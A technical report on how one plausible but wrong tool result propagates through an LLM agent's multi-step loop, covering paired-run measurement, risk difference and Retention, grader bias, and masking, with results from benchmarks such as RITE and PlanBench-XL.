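# What happens after an AI agent accepts one wrong tool result

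## The agent loop and what a silent error is

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), a neural network that generates text, to carry out a task in several steps. The program calls tools, such as a database lookup, a web search, a payment service or a robot's object detector, and the model chooses the next step based on what each tool returns. Tools sometimes return wrong results. An error message gives the agent a reason to try something else, but if a wrong value looks just like a right one, the agent may build on it for the rest of the task.

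### How the loop works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from its own instructions and the user's request and sends it to the model. The model replies either with a request for a tool call or with a message to the user, which ends the loop. If it requests a call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can take hundreds of tool calls. The pattern predates this agent. *ReAct* (2022) interleaved written reasoning with actions and added each thought to the context that the model read at the next step.

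What a tool or environment returns after an action is an observation. The growing record of messages, tool calls and observations is the history. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, a benchmark of e-commerce tasks, split one turn of the loop into three parts. First the agent $A$ chooses an action $a_t$:

$$a_t = A(q, h_t, \mathcal{T}).$$

Here $q$ is the user's query, $\mathcal{T}$ the set of available tools and $h_t$ the history at step $t$. Next the environment $E$ carries out the action and sends back the observation $o_t = E(a_t)$. Finally the program attaches both to the end of the history, an operation written with the sign $\oplus$:

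$$h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t).$$

Nothing in the rule tests whether $o_t$ is true. A false observation goes into the history exactly as a true one does.

Suppose that the call at step $j$ should return $o_j^{\star}$ but returns $\tilde{o}_j$. The next history is $h_j \oplus (a_j, \tilde{o}_j)$, the one after it is $h_j \oplus (a_j, \tilde{o}_j) \oplus (a_{j+1}, o_{j+1})$, and each later history contains all of the one before. Since the agent chooses every action from the full history, the wrong value is an input to every action after step $j$. It also affects later observations indirectly, because the agent reads $\tilde{o}_j$ before choosing the call that returns $o_{j+1}$. That observation can be accurate but about the wrong thing, as when a tool returns the correct prices for the wrong product.

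A model does not have to rely on every value in its input. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave models arithmetic problems together with the output of a deliberately broken calculator. The models tended to copy the wrong result, sometimes with an invented justification, and did far worse than they did without any tool. A short warning that the tool can make mistakes helped considerably. GPT-3.5, prompted to reason step by step, answered 46% of the problems correctly without the warning and 81% with it. These are old models and the sums were small, but the result shows that the update rule misses a distinction between the presence of a wrong value in the input, which is constant, and its influence, which depends on how the model interprets it.

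The loop has no ordinary way to remove the wrong value. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one so that the server can reuse earlier computation. Even when a setting changes, Codex usually adds a message rather than editing an earlier one. A correction therefore appears later in the prompt than the wrong value, which is still there, and the agent has to prefer the correction. The exception is compaction, in which Codex replaces a history that has grown too long with a shorter version. This might remove the wrong value, but it might also keep the value and drop the tool call that would have shown where it came from.

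### Silent errors and explicit failures

Zhang and colleagues define a silent error as a case where $\tilde{o}_j$ differs from $o_j^{\star}$ in its meaning for the task, yet remains plausible, fits the tool's schema (the declared format of its output) and carries no explicit failure signal. Their example is a tool that profiles a viewer who mostly watches local football. One of the videos mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. After an update that gives the word "blockchain" too much weight, the tool returns it as the viewer's interest instead of "local sports". Both labels are valid, so the change triggers no error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes an even simpler case, in which the reply is well formed and has the web status code 200, which means success, but the number it contains is wrong.

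An explicit failure is a tool result that signals that something went wrong, such as an error message or a report of a timeout. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, marks such failures with a field called "isError". According to the protocol's *Errors* page, a tool that fails should return a result with this field set to true, which the model can read and recover from. An accepted proposal, *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, extends this to calls with invalid arguments, on the grounds that a model that sees the error message can correct the call and retry. A silent error arrives without this mark because the tool's code has detected no problem.

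Agents respond very differently to reported errors and silent ones. Across 1,920 trials with six models, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents treated a call as a problem 91.3% of the time when it returned an openly reported error, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a well-formed wrong value. The lower figure somewhat overstates their ability to detect wrong values, since they also reported problems at a rate of 26.8% where none existed. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of long tasks with large collections of tools, agents never passed a returned error message as an argument to a later tool, but they treated plausible wrong values as grounded evidence for further calls. Error messages therefore kept false values out of later calls, although agents sometimes kept searching for tools that would use the output the failed tool was supposed to return.

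Studies draw the line between silent errors and explicit failures differently. Zhang and colleagues count a number that has shifted into a neighbouring valid range as a silent error, and a malformed, impossible or plainly out-of-range number as an explicit failure. Sun and colleagues call any wrong output silent if no error signal accompanies it. Their broken calculator sometimes returned −25 for (2 + 3) × 5, which a reader who knows the answer must be positive can reject immediately. "Blockchain" is hardly as easy to reject. Detection rates from different experiments are therefore comparable only if the planted values are about equally hard to spot. Some papers also define silent errors more broadly. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, includes results that are merely incomplete or ambiguous, if the call looks successful and nobody discloses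 the limitation. In the rest of this report, a silent error is always a result that is wrong for the task.

### Fault, error and failure

Computer engineers had terms for such chains of events long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. These terms depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. If component B relies on component A, a failure of A is an external fault for B.

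This fits agents well. When a database returns the wrong colour, that is a failure of the database and a fault for the agent that called it. The false entry in the agent's history is an error, and if the customer ends up with the wrong goods, the agent has failed too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the three terms in much this way and points out where agents differ from older systems. A conventional integrity check can establish that a stored item has not been corrupted, but that is not enough for an agent, because a colour can be stored exactly as the database sent it and still be wrong. Judging it requires knowing its meaning and its source.

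(The word "silent" can mislead readers who come from the older field. For Avižienis and colleagues a silent failure is one in which a component delivers nothing at all. What agent researchers call a silent error is closer to their "unsignaled failure".)

Many errors never lead to a failure. The system may hold a second copy of the information, or overwrite the bad part of its state in time, or simply never need it. Sun and colleagues build this into their account of tool mistakes with a task-critical threshold $\epsilon$:

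$$d(o, o^{\star}) > \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; s_{\text{task}}(\hat{y} \mid o) < s_{\text{task}}(\hat{y} \mid o^{\star}).$$

On the left, $d$ is the distance between the tool's output $o$ and the correct output $o^{\star}$. On the right, $s_{\text{task}}$ is the score that the final result $\hat{y}$ earns, first given the actual output and then given the correct one. A deviation beyond the threshold lowers the score, and intervention is needed only in that case. If a household task calls for a tomato, an object detector's error exceeds the threshold when it mistakes the tomato for an apple, but probably not when it misidentifies some bread on the same counter.

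The formula is more a definition than a method of measurement. A colour or a product category has no natural distance $d$, and nobody can determine $\epsilon$ from the value itself. An experimenter therefore has to use the right-hand side, running the task once with the wrong value and once with the correct one, then comparing the scores. This is called a paired run, because the two runs use the same task and model and differ only in the planted fault. The comparison misses any harm that the score doesn't measure. In *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) award full marks when the final database is right and the replies contain the required information. They note that an agent could earn these marks even after processing a return without asking the customer first. Such harm would stay below the formula's threshold because it wouldn't change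 the score.

### An invented example: the lamp exchange

This example is invented, but the shop resembles the retail setting of τ-bench, where an order record lists what a customer bought and a separate product record lists every variant on sale. A customer wants to exchange a lamp for a larger one in the same finish. The lamp, item 4471, is black, but the order record wrongly lists it as brass.

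| Step | What happens | The wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Order lookup | The agent retrieves the order. Item 4471 appears as a small brass lamp, 60 dollars. | Enters the history |
| 2. Variant search | The agent retrieves the product record, with all sizes and finishes. One row lists 4471 as small and black. | Open to contradiction |
| 3. Choice | The agent picks the large brass lamp, 95 dollars. The large black one costs 90. | First reuse |
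| 4. Charge | The agent charges a difference of 35 dollars. The right amount is 30. | Reuse in derived form |
| 5. Exchange | The agent writes the exchange to the shop's database. | Reuse in an action that is hard to undo |
| 6. Confirmation | The agent tells the customer that a large brass lamp is on its way. | Reuse in a message, to which the customer may object |

The mistake in the shop's data is the fault, the word "brass" in the agent's history is the error, and the wrong lamp delivered to the customer is the failure. The error is critical because the customer asked for "the same finish". If the customer had asked for a larger lamp in white, the old lamp's colour would not have affected the agent's choice.

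From step 3 onwards the agent treats "brass" as a fact, which researchers call adoption of the fault. By step 4 the word no longer appears, but the sum of 35 dollars depends on it. Someone who audits only the payment would find the arithmetic correct.

The agent's best chance to catch the mistake comes at step 2, but it could easily miss it there. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) plants nearly the same fault in τ-bench by replacing the option on an ordered item with another. The paper stresses that the product record alone does not refute the order record, since a list of valid finishes is compatible with either colour. The agent must also have established which variant the customer's item is. Here the shared number 4471 provides that link, but an agent scanning the list for large brass lamps has little reason to look at the row for a small black one. If the agent had searched for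 brass variants only, the tool would not have returned that row, and the wrong value would have filtered out the evidence against it. That search would also have been a use of the value, because *SSCBench* counts a lookup as a use when its arguments depend on the fact in question.

Only step 5 is hard to reverse. In the code that Yao and colleagues publish for τ-bench, the exchange function checks that the order has been delivered, that the new item is an available variant of the same product, and that the payment method belongs to the customer. An exchange for a large brass lamp passes all three checks, because the function receives item numbers and has no access to what the customer wanted. Once the exchange succeeds, the function changes the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". If the agent then tried to correct the mistake with a second call to swap brass for black,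 it would get the first explicit error of the episode. Resetting the agent to an earlier point in its history would not help either, because, as Wang and colleagues observe, this leaves effects on outside systems in place.

τ-bench has a rule that the invented shop lacks: before any such change, the agent must list the details and obtain an explicit yes. A customer who reads "your brass lamp" at that moment can answer that it is black. One who reads only "the larger model in the same finish" will probably agree, and the exchange goes through.

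How many later calls, sums and messages does an error like this affect before the run ends? Does anything expose it, and if so, is that before the agent acts on it? If the agent does find out, does it only correct the word "brass", or does the customer get a black lamp and five dollars back?

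## How much one wrong value lowers task success

Suppose the agent in the lamp example sends the customer a brass lamp. The wrong finish in the order record is the likely cause, but agents also fail when every tool works properly. Even if the order had listed the lamp as black, this agent might have misread the request or picked the wrong row of the product record. A single run can't show whether the wrong value caused the failure, because it doesn't show how the task would have ended without that value.

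### Paired runs and fixed prefixes

A paired run measures how much a wrong value lowers task success by having the same model attempt each task with and without the fault. Tasks too hard for the model fail both times, and tasks that don't depend on the value succeed both times. The effect of the fault appears in the pairs whose outcomes differ.

Some pairs differ by chance, because a model rarely does exactly the same thing twice. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* found that two fault-free runs of the same task left the environment in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The figure ranged from 84.4% for one version of Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41.7% for three of the other models. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) repeated identical evaluations ten times each and found that setting the temperature (the amount of randomness in a model's choice of words) to zero did not reduce the variance in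 success rates. In one configuration, the variance rose from 0.7% to 1.2%. One pair is therefore weak evidence about its own task. Over hundreds of pairs, though, chance should cause failures in clean runs about as often as in faulty ones, so its effect on the average largely cancels out, although it makes the estimate less precise.

The fault also has to reach the agent. When an agent chooses its own tool calls, a planted fault usually takes effect only on a particular call, which the agent may never make. Two of the four fault types in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* depended on a specific tool, and they took effect in only 71% and 74% of their trials. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) placed a program between agents and their tools that altered, delayed or blocked the replies. In 12.2% of the runs that should have contained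 a fault, none occurred. The average task score fell by 60% with these runs included and by 67% without them. Most of the planted faults were open error messages, so neither figure measures the harm from silent errors, but the difference shows how much including runs without a fault can lower the measured harm. In one run, the agent worked out every unit conversion from memory instead of using the converter, and it scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task.

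Discarding the runs without a fault also skews the sample toward agents and tasks that rely heavily on tools, because whether a fault takes effect depends on what the agent does.

A fixed prefix avoids this. The experimenter records a run up to and including the value under test, then has each model continue from that record. Every model therefore receives the same value after the same events. He and colleagues fixed the preceding history and injection point of each case in advance, and the fault failed to take effect in only two of 1,191 runs. The method is less realistic because the agent inherits steps it didn't choose, and it might rely on them more or less than on its own. A fixed prefix also can't show how often an agent working from scratch would reach that point.

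### Risk difference and Retention

The risk difference is the rise in the failure rate that comes with the fault:

$$\text{RD} = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{injected}) - P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{clean}).$$

Suppose that an agent attempts 200 tasks. Without the fault it gets 80 of them wrong, or 40%, and with the fault 120, or 60%. The risk difference is 20 percentage points. The pairs give the same answer. If $b$ tasks go wrong only with the fault and $c$ only without it, all the others drop out of the subtraction, and

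$$\text{RD} = \frac{b - c}{n} = \frac{50 - 10}{200} = 0.20.$$

The ten tasks in $c$ give a rough idea of how many of the 50 would have failed by chance, because a wrong value seldom helps an agent.

Retention compares success rates instead, and divides rather than subtracts:

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{silent error})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{correct value})} = \frac{0.40}{0.60} \approx 0.67.$$

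The two measures can rank agents differently by robustness. If a weaker agent's success rate drops from 30% to 10%, its risk difference is also 20 points, but its Retention is only 0.33. An operator who wants to know how many extra tasks will fail needs the risk difference. Retention is the share of an agent's original success rate that remains after the fault. Neither measure is very informative for an agent that rarely succeeds even without the fault, because its success rate has little room to fall.

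### A wrong argument in the first call

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) estimated the risk difference for agents with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. In the faulty run of each pair, a program replaced one argument in the agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid value before the tool received it. For example, it changed London to Manchester or moved a date by 180 days. The tool then worked properly and answered the altered request. Because the change came after the agent had written the call, the agent could not reject the altered argument and could only notice something odd about the result.

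Gurram wrote a grading program that uses no language model. Most of the simulated tools always return the same result for the same arguments, so the program can work out what the correct call would have returned. It accepts a run only if the agent made the required calls with the right arguments, left the right records and gave an answer whose values match the correct observation.

Across 1,085 pairs and seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% without the fault to 74.5% with it. The agents got 286 tasks wrong only with the fault and 47 only without it, so the risk difference is (286 − 47)/1,085, or 22.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). If the fault had no effect, these 333 pairs should split about evenly, and the probability of a split this uneven would be around 6 × 10⁻⁴³ by McNemar's test. The agents solved 516 tasks without the fault and got 55% of those wrong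 with it.

The grading rule accounts for a small part of the drop in task success. It fails any run in which the agent never repeats the call with the right argument, even if the final answer is correct. The program recorded this as the reason for 157 of the 286 new failures, but in 135 of those the answer also contained values that the correct observation did not support. The rule alone can therefore explain only 22 failures.

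The effect looks twice as large in the 376 pairs where the altered call executed cleanly, meaning that the agent in the faulty run executed at least one call and none of its calls had invalid arguments. In these pairs, the error rate rose by 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. Gurram calls this figure descriptive rather than causal, because the pairs were chosen by what happened in the faulty run, which the fault may already have influenced. Suppose that an agent notices that it has the weather for the wrong city and tries several more calls. If one of them is malformed, the pair is excluded. The subset would then contain too few of the agents that reacted to the fault, and the effect would look larger than it is. The clean runs are not filtered this way, so the clean and faulty runs may no longer be comparable.

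The overall figure has the opposite weakness because it includes 351 pairs, out of 1,085, in which neither run executed any tool and the wrong argument could not do harm. The grading program counts all of these runs as wrong, so almost a third of the pairs add nothing to the difference but still enlarge the total. Excluding them gives a risk difference of (286 − 47)/734, or 32.6 points, but this also selects pairs by how the runs turned out.

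Two of the seven models show almost no effect because they often executed no tool, and so received no wrong result. The risk difference was only 2.9 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.6 for Gemini-2.0-Flash, compared with 24.6 to 36.0 for the other five. Gemini-2.0-Flash executed no tool in 165 of its 175 faulty runs. It usually wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same reply, and Gurram's agent loop took the answer and stopped. GPT-4o-mini executed no call in 95 runs, and in 79 it wrote at least one call with invalid arguments. Gurram hadn't given the models the argument names. When Gurram supplied them in a later test, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy without faults rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

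Neither model was robust, and both mostly failed before a wrong value could matter. Retention would be even more misleading here than the risk difference. Gemini-2.0-Flash solved nine tasks without the fault and eight with it, so its Retention is 0.89, which looks high.

### The same pairs under other graders

Gurram also scored the 1,085 pairs using methods that are more common in agent research: a majority vote by three LLMs, GPT-4o-mini alone, and a search of the agent's answer for words from a stored reference text.

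| Grader | Wrong without fault | Wrong with fault | Risk difference, all pairs | Risk difference, calls executed cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurram's program | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 | +44.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 51.4% | 56.0% | +4.6 | +13.6 |
| Panel of three LLMs | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 | +9.6 |
| Word matching | 35.0% | 31.8% | −3.2 | −9.6 |

The panel's 2.5-point drop is not clearly different from zero, since the confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 5.6. The main problem was the references that the judges compared the answers with. They only describe the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and none contains a value that isn't already in the user's question, so a judge cannot use them to tell whether the reported temperature is right. The panel rejected about two thirds of the answers with or without the fault, and its verdicts changed almost as often for the better (91 pairs)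 as for the worse (118). Word matching gets the direction of the effect wrong, because an answer about the wrong city still shares words with the reference.

Three human annotators given the same references did no better. They labelled 100 faulty runs and agreed closely with one another, but their majority verdict differed from the program's in 18 of the 85 runs that the program could also grade. Gurram checked these 18 runs against the correct observations, which supported the program in 16 cases and the annotators in none. The other two were ambiguous.

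A little algebra shows how a judge's mistakes affect a comparison. Let $p$ be the true success rate, $Se$ the judge's sensitivity (the probability that it accepts a right answer) and $Sp$ its specificity (the probability that it rejects a wrong one). The share of answers that the judge accepts is

$$Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p) = (Se + Sp - 1)\,p + (1 - Sp).$$

If the judge is equally reliable with and without the fault, the last term cancels when one success rate is subtracted from the other, and the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by $Se + Sp - 1$. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, which makes the factor 0.85. Such a judge would have reduced Gurram's 22.0-point effect to 18.7 points, whereas the panel preserved only about a ninth of the effect.

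For DeepSeek-V3, the panel found that the fault lowered the error rate by 6.3 points, while Gurram's program found that it raised the rate by 32.6 points. A judge that is better than chance and equally reliable in both conditions can shrink an effect but can't reverse it, so the panel must either have done worse than chance on these runs or have made different mistakes in the two conditions. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) explains that the bias in a comparison depends on how the judge's errors differ between the groups, which overall accuracy does not reveal. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct a score with a sample of human labels. For a paired experiment, that sample has to include runs with and without the fault, and the labelers need to know the right values.

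LLM judges can also overestimate how often faults propagate. *AgentCheck* (2026), a tool for planting faults in agents, used an LLM judge to decide whether each fault had propagated. The average propagation rate was 52%, but the paper treats this as an upper bound because the judge may report propagation that didn't happen.

Earlier versions of Gurram's paper relied on the panel's verdicts and also gave a probability of about 0.62 that a wrong value propagates. Gurram has withdrawn that number. In most of the runs behind it, the agent's own malformed call had failed, so the wrong value was never executed. Papers that cite Gurram may still include the withdrawn number.

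### The right value, a wrong value or an error message

In Gurram's experiment, each agent reached the fault through its own steps. RITE, the e-commerce benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, instead uses fixed prefixes and tests each model at the same point with a correct value, a silently wrong value, and a tool call that openly fails. The last condition, which Gurram's experiment lacks, separates the harm of believing a false value from the harm of not having the value.

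The benchmark is based on nine workflows, sequences of tool calls that people had designed for an internal company platform. Their tasks include recommending products and writing scripts for live-stream sales. Zhang and colleagues ran copies of these workflows with anonymised inputs from production logs and recorded every step. They then selected intermediate values that a later step uses and that plausibly affect the outcome. One such value is the category of an article that a user had read, which they changed from "stocks" to "cats".

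For each value, the recording was cut off at that point and the history was prepared in three versions, with either the correct value, a plausible wrong value, or an obvious failure such as an error message or an empty field. The user's question and the standard for a right answer are the same in all three. The questions are written so that the correct and wrong values should lead to distinguishable answers. This produced 167 matched units, or 501 test cases. The wrong value appears in a tool's output in 147 units and in an argument of a later call in the other 20.

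The model then continues for up to 25 steps. Any call that exists in the recordings returns the recorded reply, so the model can always recover by calling the producer again, which returns the correct value. In practice, a faulty database might well return the same wrong value again.

The ten models succeeded at rates between 0.716 and 0.827 with the correct value and between 0.277 and 0.403 with the silently wrong value. Retention, the share of its success rate that a model kept, ranged from 0.345 for GLM-5.2 to 0.526 for Claude-Opus-4.8. Open failures lowered success rates less, to between 0.507 and 0.564. Every model did better after an open failure than after a silent error, by margins from 0.089 for Claude-Opus-4.8 to 0.265 for Qwen3.5-122B.

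GPT-5.5's success rate was 0.716 with the correct value, 0.526 after an open failure and 0.363 with the wrong value. Losing the value and having to find it again lowered the rate by 19 percentage points, and receiving a wrong value lowered it by another 16. More than half of the loss would therefore have occurred even if the tool had reported an error.

A higher success rate with correct values did not guarantee higher Retention. GPT-5.5 had the lowest success rate with correct values but the second-highest Retention, 0.507. The two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude-Opus-4.8, retained more on average than the eight open-weight models (0.517 against 0.391). Model size made no consistent difference, since Qwen3.5-35B retained 0.429 and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B retained 0.396. Close comparisons can depend on the measure used. Claude-Opus-4.8 had higher Retention than GPT-5.5, but its success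 rate fell slightly more, by 36.2 points against 35.3.

### Grading, missing runs and private data in RITE

An LLM judge, GLM-5, decided whether each RITE run had succeeded, and its disagreement with human judges casts doubt on the size of the effect. Three people independently assessed each of 100 runs. By majority vote, they judged that 89 had solved the task, whereas GLM-5 accepted only 69. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to GLM-5's stricter standard, which requires evidence for every claim that matters to the task, and note that people sometimes accepted answers that only broadly addressed the task.

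Of the 100 runs, 37 contained a silent error. The human reviewers rejected 11 of the 100, so even if all 11 had silent errors, the reviewers accepted at least 26 of the 37, or 70%. GLM-5 accepted only about a third of the silent-error runs in the benchmark as a whole. By the human verdicts, Retention in this sample is at least 0.70, well above the 0.345 to 0.526 that GLM-5's verdicts produce.

The human figure may itself be wrong. The sample is small, and its runs may have been unusually successful, since GLM-5's rates across the whole benchmark predict about 53 acceptances rather than 69. The human graders may also have been too lenient, as Gurram's annotators were with fluent answers that no tool result supported. But GLM-5's strictness may have lowered measured success more in one condition than in another, and Zhang and colleagues report the agreement only for all 100 runs together. The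 claim that a silent error halves success therefore depends on GLM-5's standard. All ten models show the same pattern, but this is less reassuring than it seems because GLM-5 graded all of them.

Missing runs are a smaller problem. Zhang and colleagues lost or excluded about 5% of the scheduled runs, mostly because a tool had malfunctioned. The losses were slightly uneven, with 71 runs in the correct-value condition, 95 in the silent-error condition and 108 in the open-failure condition. As with Gurram's subset, whether a run was counted depended on events after the fault, but here that can't change the results much. If every ungraded silent-error run had succeeded, the average success rate in that condition would have risen only from about 0.33 to about 0.37.

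Nobody outside the company can currently repeat the experiment. The workflows and logs are private, and the company will release the code only if an internal review approves it, which may take several months. By contrast, Gurram has published the tasks, the recorded runs and the grading program.

The weakness of Gurram's study is the age of its models. All seven, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, date from before the middle of 2025, and RITE's are considerably newer. Current models could raise or lower the harm Gurram measured. They would make fewer malformed calls, so the wrong argument would take effect more often, but they might also be better at noticing a result about the wrong city.

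The two experiments found similar Retention. Gurram's agents solved 516 tasks without the fault and 277 with it, a Retention of 0.54. In the subset where calls executed cleanly, Retention was 0.39, close to RITE's average of 0.42. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the tasks, faults, models and graders were very different. Gurram's result is firmer evidence that a single wrong value causes a substantial loss, because its grader has the correct values and uses no language model. RITE's result is more relevant to recent models, but the size of the loss it found is less certain.

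### How the choice of faults affects the result

Some large collections of agent errors cannot show how often errors lead to failure, because they include only runs that failed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, took successful runs by teams of agents, corrupted an action at a random step and let the run continue from there. They kept the new run only if it failed, and moved on to the next task after the first failure. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, also kept only failed runs, 9,533 in total. If a system failed after 100 of 1,000 planted errors, such a collection would contain only the 100 failures, and a reader could not calculate the 10% failure rate without knowing how many runs were discarded. The filter suits the collections' purpose, which is to train models to find the step or agent responsible for a failure.

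He and colleagues use a milder filter. They plant a fault only in tasks that the agent has already solved without one, to avoid spending runs on tasks it can't solve. The fault cannot affect which tasks are chosen, because the choice depends only on the clean run. But an agent that solved a task once may fail it the next time even without a fault, and a simple count would include that failure among those caused by the fault. Some of the 55% of solved tasks that Gurram's agents got wrong with the altered argument may also have failed without it. A second clean run of each task would show how many such failures to expect.

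The effect also depends on which value is wrong, which may be why *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* finds hardly any effect. Runs with a silently corrupted result ended in the same state as a clean run 60.4% of the time. Two clean runs agreed 63.3% of the time, so the difference is within ordinary variation. The study corrupted whatever result came back at a chosen moment, whether or not the rest of the task depended on it. For example, it could change a number by 20 to 60% or drop an item from a list. RITE includes only values that a later step uses, and its questions are meant to depend on them.

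The two studies also count different things as harm. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* checks only the final state of the environment, such as files, bookings and messages. If an agent reads a wrong balance and reports it to the user, the environment is still correct, so the run counts as a full recovery. The measure is also imprecise. The confidence interval for the agreement between clean runs is 53% to 73%, so a moderate loss could easily go undetected.

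## How a wrong value passes from one step to the next

A wrong value affects the outcome only if a later step uses it. The agent may copy the value into a tool call, base a calculation, choice or plan on it, write it to a database or memory, pass it to another agent, or repeat it in the final answer.

### The run as a dependency graph

One way to trace these uses is to draw the run as a dependency graph. Each tool result, decision and message is a node, and an arrow leads from one node to another if the agent or a tool used the first to produce the second. A value's descendants are all the nodes you can reach from it by following the arrows. If the graph includes every dependency, a wrong value can change only its descendants.

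Zhang and colleagues used such graphs to decide where to insert RITE's faults. The company's workflows have fixed connections, so each execution log records which steps received each step's output.

In the test, the agent extends the graph through its own choices. GLM-5.2 had to profile a user interested in news about the battery maker CATL and in ways to earn money with AI, then choose finance or pets as the subject of recommended live streams and supply keywords. Zhang and colleagues had changed the category of one article in the user's reading history from "Finance/Stocks" to "Pet/Cat". They left the rest of the record unchanged, including a long reading time.

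```
article record: Pet/Cat --> guess: likes pets --> keyword request --> cat food, litter --> answer: pets
                                   ^
video summaries (accurate) --------+
```

The agent took the category and the reading time as strong evidence of an interest in pets, and requested summaries of the videos the user had watched. The videos covered comedy, daily life and public speaking. None were about pets or finance, but the agent treated the lack of finance videos as support for its guess. It then requested keywords for a pet lover, and the keyword tool returned canned cat food, cat litter and similar products. In its final answer, the agent recommended the pet domain and gave the article record as its main justification.

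The wrong category began as an assumption that shaped how the agent read other evidence, then became a request to a tool, and finally a list of products. It affected the agent's interpretation of the video summaries but not the summaries themselves, whose content would have been the same with the correct record. By misinterpreting them, the agent used accurate evidence to support a false conclusion.

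When an agent chooses its own steps, nobody can tell with certainty from a log which steps depended on the wrong value, because the value might have influenced any later decision. A text search can easily find a copied order number, but it can't find an assumption that kept the agent from looking something up. Comparing paired runs, one with the wrong value and one without, helps here too. Steps that differ more often between the faulty and clean runs than between two clean runs probably depend on the value.

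### Masking

Even a step that uses the wrong value may give the right result. Suppose that a step computes $f(x, z)$, where $x$ is the value in question and $z$ stands for all its other inputs. If the tool returned $\tilde{x}$ instead of $x$, the error stops at this step whenever

$$f(\tilde{x}, z) = f(x, z).$$

Masking occurs when a later step gives the same result for the wrong value as for the correct one. In one RITE task, the workflow only checked whether the average watch time cleared a threshold of 60 seconds. The correct average was 64 seconds and the planted one was 77, so both passed, and everything that depended on the outcome of the check stayed the same.

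The protection applies only to these numbers and this use. A shift of the same size, from 54 to 67 seconds, would have crossed the threshold. If the agent also quoted the average watch time in a report to the seller, the report would be wrong even though the decision was right.

A wrong value can also do less harm when the agent's other inputs contain the correct information. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted mistakes in the memory of an agent that stores text and images from long conversations. A distorted record raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when another record or a stored image did.

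To estimate how often masking occurs in RITE, Zhang and colleagues used GLM-5 to judge whether an agent that faithfully used the wrong value would reach a different business conclusion, such as recommending another product. By this estimate, 146 of the 167 values (87.4%) would change the conclusion. The table compares this share with Retention for each type of error.

| Type of error | Planted values | Would change the result | Retention |
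|---|---|---|---|
| Category too broad or too narrow | 17 | 100.0% | 0.180 |
| Neighbouring category | 20 | 95.0% | 0.292 |
| Wrong attribute of the right person or item | 35 | 94.3% | 0.562 |
| Similar wording with a different meaning | 40 | 92.5% | 0.382 |
| Similar but wrong person or item | 23 | 82.6% | 0.608 |
| Number in a neighbouring range | 32 | 65.6% | 0.297 |

Wrong numbers are the easiest errors to mask, probably because workflows often only compare a number with a threshold. A category, by contrast, often determines the recommendation directly. But masking did not help the agents much. Retention for shifted numbers was among the lowest, although about a third of the shifts should not have changed the result.

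The overall averages show the same discrepancy. Mean Retention was 0.416 for all 167 values and 0.408 for the 146 that would change the result. If the agents' success rates with correct values were similar in both groups, Retention for the remaining 21 values was about 0.47. It should have been close to 1 if those values were fully masked, meaning they had no effect on the result. GLM-5's strict grading may explain this, because an answer with the right recommendation but the wrong watch time could fail. GLM-5 may also have misjudged which values were masked. The human reviewers checked its verdicts on task success but not on masking.

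The 87.4% figure does not apply to tool results in general, because Zhang and colleagues chose only values that were likely to matter. Ordinary tool results also contain fields that no later step reads, and a mistake in one of those fields has no effect.

### Copying a value into the next tool call

*PlanBench-XL* measures the most direct form of propagation, in which the agent passes a returned value unchanged to another tool. The benchmark contains 327 retail queries and 1,665 tools. The agent cannot see the full list of tools, so it has to search for them by describing the information it has or wants. Each tool turns certain types of data into another type, for example an order number into a refund status. The values come from an invented database and cannot be guessed, so the agent has to chain tools together. The shortest solutions take between five and nine calls, and the agent has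 up to 100 turns.

Many of the tools are decoys. For each of 185 working tools, *PlanBench-XL* includes five similar ones, 925 in all, whose descriptions openly admit that their results are outdated, unreliable or unavailable. In a harder version of the test, the environment also replaces some of the working tools that the agent needs. If it removes the tool for refund statuses, the replacement does one of three things:

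- It fails openly, with an error message.
- It fails silently, by returning a value that contradicts its own description.
- It does a related but different job, such as looking up the status of the order.

The replacements always leave at least one route to the answer. Without replacements, Gemini-3.1-Pro answered 77.1% of the queries correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 51.9%. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to around 30% when only one route was left, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest. For every model tested, silent failures lowered accuracy more than either of the other two kinds of replacement. Since all three kinds remove the same tools, the additional loss must come from what the replacements return.

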